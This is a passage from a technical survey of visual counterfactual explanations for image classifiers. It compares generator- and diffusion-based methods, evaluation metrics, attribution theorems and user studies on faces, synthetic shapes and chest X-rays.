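Another option is to stay in pixel space and change the classifier. Robust training mostly removes sensitivity to unrealistic changes. If it reduced the factor of 10 in the two-pixel example to 0.1, the gradient would be (0.6, 0.4). By the same formula, the smallest change that flips the decision would then darken the pixels by 59 and 39 steps, which is visible and fairly natural. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) relies on this effect, combining robust classifiers with a distance that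 favours compact changes. As with saliency maps, the result explains the robust classifier and not the ordinary one.

### Searching a generator's code

Most methods keep the classifier and restrict the pictures. They use a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, its latent code, into a realistic picture. In the version given by *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the program finds a code whose picture resembles the original and then repeats

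z ← z + η · ∇_z f(G(z))

where f is the output to be raised and η is the step size. This is still gradient ascent, but on the code. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the code, one small step changes the picture by η · J Jᵀ ∇f. The pixel gradient passes through a filter that lets through only changes the generator can draw.

In the two-pixel example, a generator that always draws two equal pixels is G(z) = (z, z). The derivative with respect to z is only 10.5 − 9.5 = 1, because the large opposing sensitivities mostly cancel. The program uses the same noisy gradient as before and produces the result in the last row of the table.

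*LeapFactual* (2025) describes several variants, including a search through normalizing flows, which are generators that can also run backwards, from an image to the exact code that produces it. Other generators only approximate the original image when they rebuild it from its code, and the approximation may lack whatever the classifier was responding to.

StylEx, from *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), addresses this in training. It uses a GAN (generative adversarial network), in which a generator is trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. StylEx also trains the generator to redraw a picture so that the classifier gives about the same output as for the original. It then changes the generator's style settings one at a time and keeps those that affect the classifier most. For a classifier of cats and dogs, one setting opened the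 animal's mouth and another changed its pupils. A single setting tends to control one visible attribute, though nothing guarantees it.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. To make a counterfactual, the program adds moderate noise to a photograph and steers the noise removal towards the target class. The added noise destroys fine detail, which the model replaces with plausible new detail.

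The classifier, however, was trained on clean images and can't reliably classify partly denoised ones. DiME, the first method of this kind, therefore finishes the denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean image, which is slow. FastDiME instead estimates the clean image in a single step each time, which is faster but less accurate.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, designed a method called SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer):

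1. Train a smooth copy of the classifier to imitate its outputs, using smoother activation functions and altered training pictures.
2. Start with the original photograph, z.
3. Add noise to z, clean it with the diffusion model and compute the smooth copy's output.
4. Backpropagate through the copy and the whole cleaning process, and move z a small step towards the other class.
5. Undo changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph.
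6. Reset parts of z to the original pixels, so that only a limited region changes.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the *original* classifier changes its decision.
8. Save the picture and start again from step 2 for a different counterfactual.

Step 4 filters the gradient much as a latent code does. Bender and colleagues tested SCE on artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background to see what each part of the method contributes. The square's brightness determines the class, but it matched the background's brightness in most training pictures, and the network had learned to use the background.

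| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Flips that transfer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Without the diffusion model | 49% | 41% | 33% |
| Without the smooth copy | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| Without limits on the changed region | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| Without the rule against repeats | 98% | 89% | 90% |

A flip transfers if it also changes the decision of a second network, trained from a different random start to imitate the first. An adversarial pattern that exploits one network's particular weights usually doesn't transfer. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining on counterfactuals labelled by a simulated user with perfect knowledge.

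Without the diffusion model, fewer than half of the flips transferred. Removing the smooth copy made the results even worse. A generator restricts the search to realistic pictures, but the classifier's output can be just as irregular across those pictures, and the search gets stuck.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from work on noisy saliency maps, using a SmoothGrad map to choose where to edit. It mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise and edits this mixture repeatedly at the same noise level, using a generator that produces a clean picture in one step. For smiles in a set of small face pictures, it takes the top 5% of pixels in the map, keeps their largest connected region and slightly enlarges it. Editing stops once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 85%, or after 15 rounds.

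### Flip rate, closeness and realism

Most papers report three kinds of score, described in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025). The flip rate is the share of pictures for which the method changes the decision. There are many measures of how close the altered picture is to the original, such as the similarity of the two faces according to a face-recognition network, or the number of attributes other than the target that have changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the statistics of a standard network's representations of altered and real pictures.

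FID has a loophole: a method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect zero. The split version, sFID, divides the photographs into two halves and compares altered pictures from one half with originals from the other. Zeng and colleagues give these results for adding or removing a smile in face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels:

| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity (higher is closer) | Attributes changed | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower is better) |
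|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.0% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 18.10 | 27.7 |
| ACE (2023) | 95.0% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| RCSB (2025) | 98.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 3.04 | 20.0 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 99.4% | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.51 | 18.1 |
| FiRe (2026) | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.98 | 17.9 |

ACE makes an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a meaningful one. RCSB edits a fixed region, while MaskDiME adjusts the region according to the classifier's gradient. FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals for smaller face images in 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time.

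FiRe's lead in realism is smaller than its FID suggests. Its sFID is barely better than MaskDiME's, and much of its FID advantage comes from stopping early. Without early stopping, its FID was 3.47. Stopping early leaves more of the photograph unchanged, which improves FID whether or not the edit explains anything.

Flip rates near 100% are less reassuring than they look, too. In the SCE experiments, Bender and colleagues recorded both how often each method changed the decision and what share of those flips transferred:

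| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99% / 98% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 78% | 81% / 93% |
| Blond hair | 51% / 80% | 92% / 64% | 75% / 52% | 91% / 98% |
| Smile, with a planted tag | 34% / 56% | 89% / 12% | 58% / 15% | 94% / 100% |
| Tumour in tissue | 57% / 29% | 93% / 45% | 78% / 60% | 53% / 100% |

In the third task, the researchers added a mark like a copyright tag to one corner of the training photographs, so that the mark correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 89% of the decisions, but only about one flip in eight transferred. Although DiME passed every change through a diffusion model, it still produced mostly adversarial examples.

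Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that the transfer test has its own loophole, because a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data will pass it. They also drop realism and closeness scores. FID, a realism score, is computed over a set of images rather than a single explanation, and many faint changes score better on closeness than one clear change that a person can read.

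DiDAE changes a photograph without following gradients for each picture. A large pretrained network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a dictionary supplies directions for changing those numbers, ideally one per concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves the numbers along one direction, as far as the values seen in real pictures allow, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result. On small artificial pictures this takes about a fiftieth of a second, whereas SCE takes most of a minute.

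| Method | Blond hair: transferring flips, share of all pictures | Blond hair: gain | Tumour: transferring flips, share of all pictures | Tumour: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20% | 16% | 50% | −4% |
| FastDiME | 8% | 13% | 35% | 15% |
| SCE | 97% | 23% | 43% | 22% |
| DiDAE | 59% | 36% | 58% | 35% |

On blond hair, SCE produced far more transferring flips than DiDAE but less improvement after retraining. In a random sample, many of SCE's altered faces had masks or odd textures painted on them, which may be the kind of pattern that fools both networks. On the grey squares, however, DiDAE's gain was 77%, against 91% for SCE. Gain also measures only whether the pictures help repair a classifier when a teacher with the right answers labels them, and a person looking at one picture has no such teacher.

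### Many valid answers

A photograph usually has many counterfactuals, and a user who sees only one may take it for the only reason behind the decision. For example, SCE could turn "blond" into "not blond" by darkening the hair or by making the face look more male. Neither image alone would show that the classifier uses both features.

Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several diverse counterfactuals. They also warn that a feature the counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have affected the prediction. For some black students, the law school counterfactuals changed the student's race as well as the exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but that doesn't show race was irrelevant to their predictions. The same caution applies to the unchanged parts of an altered photograph.

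So the variety comes more from the classifier than from a fault in the method. But it means one picture can establish only that this particular combination of changes is enough to change the decision.

### What the generator adds, hides or cannot draw

A more serious objection is that the altered picture depends on the generator as well as the classifier. If most blond people in the generator's training pictures are women, changing a person's hair colour may also change their apparent sex, even if the classifier looks only at hair. Parafita and Vitrià describe the general problem that a search starting from the desired decision can change an irrelevant factor because doing so makes the relevant one more likely. Generators also add unrealistic details. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an older guided diffusion method made people smile by giving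 them glowing teeth, and the realism of its images fell sharply as the flip rate approached 100%.

Testing each change separately partly addresses this problem. To check whether the hair affected the decision, one can paste only the new hair into the original photograph and run the classifier again. Running the generator without steering it towards another class shows which changes it makes anyway. Neither check can separate changes to the same pixels, as when a face becomes both older and more male. DiDAE's separate directions are meant for such cases, but how well they work depends on the quality of the dictionary.

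The generator can also hide the feature that the classifier relies on. Suppose that feature is a watermark and the generator was trained only on photographs without watermarks. The watermark disappears when the generator reconstructs the image, and no search through the generator's latent codes can restore it. If changing the face also flips the decision, the user gets a realistic but misleading explanation.

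Training the generator on the classifier's own training images helps, because the generator then also learns to draw the artefact. FiRe's generator was trained on chest X-rays, some showing pacemakers, and the method flipped every decision in a test that called for removing the pacemaker. In the test with the planted tag, retraining on SCE's counterfactuals removed 70% of the classifier's errors. The generator must be able to draw the tag, but this is evidently not enough, since retraining on counterfactuals from ACE, FastDiME and DiME, which used the same type of diffusion model, removed 38%, 8% and 3% of the errors.

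Varied photographs are harder to edit this way than faces. The DiDAE researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, with the jet of water as a planted shortcut. They calculated that editing the jet would flip 444 decisions. When the generator drew the pictures, 109 decisions changed, and in 92 of those the jet had changed as intended. That was still enough to rank the shortcut first. A classifier of railway cars relied on rail tracks, but the edited pictures often rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails. Bender and colleagues suspect that realistic pictures of such varied scenes form separate clusters with no smooth path between them, but they haven't tested this.

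The 33% gain for SCE without a generator suggests that dropping the generator is not a good solution. Realism may still be the wrong thing to maximise. The SCE paper argues that correctly revealing the feature matters more than how good the image looks.

### Metrics and people

Two recent studies, both using tables of named features rather than images, tested whether people value what the metrics measure. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The study compared these ratings with seven standard metrics, including closeness and the number of features changed.

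Over all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. It measures how much nearer the altered case lies to examples of its new class than to those of any other. The rest had correlations below 0.1. Within single data sets, some correlations were stronger, but they differed in direction. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred few, small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. The best rating on their scale was 1, so these preferences would be reversed unless they flipped the scale first. Combining metrics hardly helped, and most combinations predicted ratings worse than guessing the average. With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, the study could detect only strong relationships, but it is reasonable to expect a strong relationship from a metric meant to replace human judgment.

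Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of changes that would turn a refused loan into an approved one. People chose the alternative closer to the original application 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement might be higher for ordinary pairs, because the researchers had picked pairs in which plain closeness disagreed with closeness weighted by how hard they thought each change would be. In explaining their choices, participants differed widely over which changes would be hard to make, and they rejected some options because a single change was too large. In a second study with 41 people, a model with weights and limits specific to each person predicted 84% of choices.

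Much of this concerns the effort a change takes, but nobody has to carry out the changes to a photograph. The most relevant evidence for images comes from asking people to make counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual explanations for misclassified images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures that a network had misclassified, such as handwritten digits, and asked them to edit each one so that the network would classify it correctly. They compared these edits with the ones counterfactual programs made to the same pictures.

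People made meaningful changes that were larger than necessary and brought the picture closer to a typical member of the intended class. To get a network to classify a badly written 9 correctly, a person might close the whole loop, while a program would change only the few grey pixels needed to change the decision. The person's edit would count as the worse explanation under the usual scores, which measure closeness to the original image.

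## Attributions and counterfactuals on the same tasks

An attribution and a counterfactual can explain the same decision quite differently. For a function of two features, we can work out by hand what each method returns and see why the results differ.

### When either feature is enough

Take the earlier network that recognises a dog from either eye. Let x₁ and x₂ be the visibility of the two eyes, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (in full view), and let the output be

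f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

Both eyes are in view, so the output is 1. A second network, g = x₁x₂, outputs 1 only when both eyes are in view, so it also outputs 1 for this picture.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Either eye is enough (f) | Both eyes are needed (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | What would a tiny change to one feature do? | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Removing one feature | What if this eye were hidden? | Output stays at 1 | Output falls to 0 |
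| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to each feature? | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Nearest counterfactual | What is the smallest change that lowers the output to ½? | Both eyes fade to 0.29 | Both eyes fade to 0.71 |

The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 when the other eye is in full view. SmoothGrad also gives 0, because the noise in x₂ averages out. Integrated gradients follows the line where both features equal α. The derivative there is 1 − α, which averages ½. For the counterfactual, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) has to equal ½, and the smallest change that achieves this lowers each feature by 0.71.

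Integrated gradients produces the same attributions for both networks, so a user can't learn from it whether the dog would still be recognisable with one eye covered. The gradient differs between the two networks, but it would also be (0, 0) for a network that ignored eyes. The counterfactual requires a change of length 1 for the first network and 0.41 for the second. Even so, a user who saw just one picture with two faded eyes couldn't tell whether both eyes had to fade. For g, fading only one eye by half would also have lowered the output to ½.

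Saturation also affects the search for counterfactuals. A program that follows the gradient of f can't start from the original picture, because the gradient there is zero, so it has to start from a slightly altered one.

### When one feature is a distractor

In the earlier lighting example, pixel 1 is x₁ = z + n and pixel 2 is x₂ = n, where z is the class and n is the lighting. The classifier's score is x₁ − x₂. For a picture of class 1 with lighting 0.4, the pixels are (1.4, 0.4) and the score is 1. At least three alternative pictures could serve as the counterfactual, and also as the baseline for integrated gradients.

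| Alternative | Change | Altered picture | Integrated gradients from this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the decision boundary | (−0.5, +0.5) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Nearest realistic picture of the other class | (−1, +1) | (0.4, 1.4) | (1, 1) |
| Same lighting, other class | (−2, 0) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (2, 0) |

The first altered picture belongs to neither class, because the two pixels of a real picture always differ by 1. The second could be real only if the lighting had risen from 0.4 to 1.4. Only the third, a causal counterfactual that changes z, keeps the distractor n unchanged.

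A program that selects pictures by closeness and realism would not favor the third picture over the second. Both are realistic, and the third changes the original by a length of 2, against 1.41 for the second. The sum of absolute changes is 2 for both. To select the third, the program needs the information that the lighting affects both pixels and that the class doesn't affect the lighting.

Wilming and colleagues showed that the nearest counterfactual changes the suppressor whenever its noise is correlated with the other pixel's. They warn that users may wrongly conclude that the suppressor is correlated with the decision or even influences it. They are right about the correlation, but the suppressor does influence the decision, because the classifier uses it. The causal counterfactual does not show that influence, so it suits the pathologist from the earlier example better than someone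 debugging the classifier.

The last column shows how much the attribution depends on the same choice. With a black baseline, the attributions were 1.4 and −0.4. With the causal counterfactual as the baseline, the same formula and classifier give the distractor an attribution of exactly zero.

### What an attribution can't tell about a change

The networks with outputs f and g had identical integrated gradients but reacted differently to a hidden eye. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is a general problem. They consider a user who has one feature's attribution and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature changed by up to δ while the others stayed fixed. For example, the user might ask whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the network reacts to a watermark at all.

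The main theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

A single feature is enough to see the idea. Let its value be 1 and its baseline 0. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Here are four possible functions:

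| Function | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0, through 1 at the input | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1.1 at 0.9, then falls through 1 at the input | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Equals 1 everywhere | 0 | None |

The first three models have the same attribution but each behaves differently near the input, and the last two have different attributions even though they behave identically there. Because the attribution method is linear, adding functions of other features leaves this feature's attribution unchanged, so the example extends to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model with both.

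They state the result in the language of statistical tests. The user has some rule for deciding between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", on the basis of the attribution. The rule's specificity is its chance of being right about a model with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right about one with the second, each in the worst case. For any rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

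Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0. No use of the attribution can guarantee more.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the effect of a change.

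This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong about trained networks. A user who knew that the output always moves in one direction as the feature increases could read that direction from the sign of the feature's integrated gradient. The theorem shows that the user needs such knowledge and can't get it from the attribution.

#### How often the sign is wrong

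Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case, using models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input x = 1. They conclude that the attribution differs in sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. This result requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition the printed statement omits.

For n = 2, suppose the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. If the baseline is always 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs disagree only 2% of the time. In this example, a baseline close to the input makes the attribution a much better guide to nearby changes. This is an argument for counterfactual baselines, although the theorem rules out a guarantee for them too.

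A counterfactual baseline also leaves many pixels unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover those pixels, but integrated gradients gives each of them an attribution of zero no matter how sensitive the network's output is to them, so their attributions are no more informative.

#### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, three of them image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. Then they tested whether attributions could predict if raising the feature raised the output, and if the feature affected the output more than most others did.

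SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of named features, but they were also near chance on images.

The failure of gradients on images is surprising, because Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is always right about sufficiently small changes. Part of the reason may be that a single pixel hardly affects the output. When the researchers tried much smaller changes, the output often stayed the same within the computer's precision. The test also involves changing one pixel alone, which almost never happens in photographs.

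Their recommendation is to run the network on the changed input. Suppose a model's output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect whether a change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by ε. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

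A search for a counterfactual is a more efficient version of the same approach, because it runs the network on altered pictures and uses the results to choose the next ones. If the search finds nothing, the network may still be sensitive to a change that it missed. One counterfactual gives the output for only one other picture, so two networks can share it and differ everywhere else.

### Maps made from counterfactuals

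A heatmap can show which parts of a counterfactual changed the classifier's prediction. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) use a CycleGAN to translate an image into another class. A CycleGAN is a pair of generators that learn to translate images between two classes without matched examples. The researchers keep the translated image if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 80%, and use it in place of the usual baseline in integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and similar methods.

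The CycleGAN is trained on the data without using the classifier, so it may change features that have no effect on the classifier's output. The attribution is meant to identify the changes that do affect it. This partly answers the objection that a counterfactual reflects the generator's behavior as well as the classifier's.

To score a map, Eckstein and colleagues copy its highest-ranked region from the original image into the counterfactual. If that region contains what separates the classes, the classifier should assign the hybrid to the original class. They repeat this with increasingly large regions and take the area under the resulting curve, so a high score means that a small region restores the original class.

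They tested the maps on handwritten digits and three other sets of images. One contains electron microscope pictures of fruit-fly synapses, which the network can sort by neurotransmitter although human experts can't. The other two are artificial. In one, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in the other, on which of three shapes is missing. The arrows in the table point from the ordinary method to the version with a counterfactual.

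| Data set | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Difference between the two pictures | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.28 → 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even triangles | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Missing shape | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual improved every method on every data set. On the missing-shape task, ordinary integrated gradients did no better than a random map, which is consistent with its difficulty handling features whose absence matters.

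But the test strongly favours the new maps. It swaps pixels between the original image and its counterfactual, so a pixel that is the same in both can't affect the score. The new versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT automatically give such pixels an attribution of zero, while the ordinary versions have no information about where the two images differ.

The fourth column shows how much this matters. Subtracting one picture from the other, without looking inside the classifier, matches or beats integrated gradients with a counterfactual baseline on three of the four data sets. The exception is the synapse data set, where subtraction scored 0.63, integrated gradients 0.75 and DeepLIFT 0.79, so the classifier's gradients helped separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. In one example, the resulting mask picked out a subtle change of brightness in the gap between two nerve cells.

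The method needs a CycleGAN for every pair of classes: 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for ImageNet's thousand. The classes also have to look fairly similar. Eckstein and colleagues don't expect a useful translation from a mouse to a tree, and they discard images whose translation fails, so the method can't explain every decision.

Elisha and colleagues propose a test of contrastive maps that needs no generated picture. For a map that explains why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", they black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. If the map highlights what separates the breeds, the husky's lead should shrink quickly. An ordinary deletion score follows only one probability, so a map can score well by highlighting features that both breeds share. The blacked-out pictures are as unnatural as in any removal test,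 although they report similar trends when they fill the pixels in other ways.

*RoentMod*, a system that edits chest X-rays, uses counterfactuals and then attributions to look for shortcuts in medical classifiers. It adds signs of one disease to a real X-ray that shows none. Human readers check the edited scans, and the researchers drop those that look unrealistic or show an unintended disease. They then record how the classifier's predictions for various conditions change. Because classifiers scale their probabilities differently, the researchers convert each probability to a percentile among that classifier's predictions for all scans. A changed prediction shows that the classifier is responding to something in the edited scan, and saliency maps help to show whether that is the area with the added disease.

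### Predicting the classifier's decisions

User studies measure at least four things: whether people like an explanation, whether they trust the system more, whether they can predict its decisions, and whether they notice its mistakes. An explanation that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested prediction with chest X-rays and a network that detects pneumonia with 91.7% accuracy. They made counterfactuals with a CycleGAN trained both to produce realistic pictures and to change the classifier's decision. It changed the decision for 94.7% of the test pictures, compared with only 37.8% for a CycleGAN trained without the classifier, the kind Eckstein and colleagues used.

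The analysis covered 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw only counterfactuals, only LIME maps or only maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network as shares of relevance. Participants could use a slider to blend the original X-ray into the explanation. For each of 12 X-rays, half of which the network had misclassified, they gave their own diagnosis, predicted the network's and then saw its actual diagnosis.

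The table gives the advantage of the counterfactual group in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Measure | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network's decision | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the network looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

An advantage of 1.5 standard deviations is very large. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 93% of the counterfactual group did better than the average member of the other groups.

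The prediction task gives counterfactuals an unfair advantage, though. Participants saw the explanation before they predicted the decision, and a counterfactual always shows the opposite class. Lungs that became clearer as the slider moved meant the network's decision was "pneumonia", and lungs that became cloudier meant it was "healthy". Anyone who noticed this could work out the decision without understanding anything else about the network. The LIME and LRP maps showed only where the supporting evidence was, which was in much the same places for both decisions. A fairer test would have participants predict the network's decisions on new X-rays without seeing an explanation.

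The written descriptions are better evidence. After the 12 X-rays, participants explained what they thought the network paid attention to, and two annotators checked whether they mentioned cloudiness for pneumonia and clarity for healthy lungs. The counterfactual group did clearly better. People who had seen heatmaps often named places, such as the spine, the abdomen or the armpits. Heatmaps show location, but the relevant feature in this task was how cloudy the lungs were.

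Mertes and colleagues expect the advantage to be largest for such differences in texture and make no claim about tasks that depend on where objects are. They also note that their images exaggerate the differences between classes, because the generator is trained to make the classifier nearly certain of the other class. This exaggeration may help beginners but annoy experts.

The LIME group was much worse than the counterfactual group at predicting and describing the network's behaviour, but trusted the system about as much. The counterfactual group was more confident, but only in its correct predictions.

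### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Explanations also need to be tested against simpler ways of learning about a network. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared counterfactuals with a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score. The grid shows which pictures the network is sure about but doesn't explain why.

They designed pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, made of blocks. The position of the legs defines the animal. When the legs are ambiguous, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps to tell them apart. The shape of the blocks is also correlated with the animal, but the background and the posture are unrelated to it.

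The classifier was an invertible network, so the original image can be reconstructed exactly from the network's internal features. To make a counterfactual, the program moves these features in the direction that changes the score and runs the network backwards. This requires no separate generator, which could itself add or hide features.

Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers.

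| Attribute | Correct answers, counterfactuals | Correct answers, picture grid |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the main feature and the hidden colour bias, but also led more people to believe that the background mattered. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned this, 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant.

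Those people had a point, because the background does affect the network's decisions. Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect of changing one attribute while keeping the others fixed. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of decisions and changing the block shape flipped 3.9%, and the typical effects on the score were almost equal (0.52 and 0.58). Changing the shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background raised it in some pictures and lowered it in others. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant and background as irrelevant. That is reasonable for finding systematic biases, but a counterfactual that changes the background may be correct for a single picture.

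A third group saw concept explanations, which highlighted regions in example pictures for each of five patterns that a program had found inside the network. Only 32% of their answers were correct, below the 50% expected from guessing. One participant complained that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. No group saw saliency maps, but these would have the same problem, since colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

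Sixt and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people relied on the network's predictions more than on the explanations. That may be one reason the plain grid did so well. In their pilot studies, participants approved networks they knew to be biased, which showed that asking people whether a network is fit for use is a poor test.

### Noticing mistakes

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) compares counterfactuals with the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Two radiologists, with two and twelve years of experience, each looked at 240 X-rays for which a network had predicted one of six conditions. Half of the predictions were false alarms. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with all three attribution maps and once with a counterfactual, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the prediction was correct.

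The counterfactual was a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappeared. An autoencoder kept the changes realistic, and a heatmap beside the video marked where they occurred. The comparison is therefore between attribution maps and a counterfactual shown with a heatmap.

Ideally, an explanation would raise radiologists' confidence in correct predictions and lower it for false alarms. The counterfactuals raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). Confidence in false alarms also rose by 0.04 points, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.57). The gap between the two therefore widened by only 0.11 points, and the radiologists became no better at spotting false alarms.

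The results varied by condition:

| Condition | Change in confidence, correct predictions | Change in confidence, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| All six conditions | +0.15 | +0.04 |

The network sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. In the video the port shrank, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also came to suspect that the network recognised a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. Counterfactuals should expose errors like these. But mass and atelectasis were the two best results of the six, so the counterfactuals' advantage on them may be partly luck, and two radiologists are too few to generalise from.

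The effect on correct predictions is about a sixth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the effects Mertes and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things in very different people. A radiologist already knows what pneumonia looks like and can often work out from a highlighted area what the network might have seen there, whereas most of Mertes and colleagues' participants couldn't. The radiologists also had no shortcut available, because they knew the prediction and had to judge whether it was right.

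More recent medical work doesn't always include that comparison. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* compares its method with GANterfactual, a diffusion method called MoPaDi, and a simple procedure that pastes in a region from the most similar positive scan. All four methods produce counterfactuals, so the results can't show whether a doctor would do better with a heatmap.

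### Letting people make the changes

A program generated the counterfactuals in these studies, but in *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) people chose the changes themselves. The 24 participants saw explanations of a bird classifier as heatmaps, lists of concepts or typical image regions. Each kind came in four versions: a static one, one with a slider that hid less important parts, one that named the bird's parts under the cursor, and one that let people edit the bird. In the last version, people used six menus to change features such as the colour of a wing, and the prediction and explanation changed accordingly.

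The explanations were mock-ups, so the study tests how people read explanations and can't show whether they are faithful. Half of the participants found the editable version overwhelming. Participants significantly preferred the version with named parts, but their ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between versions.

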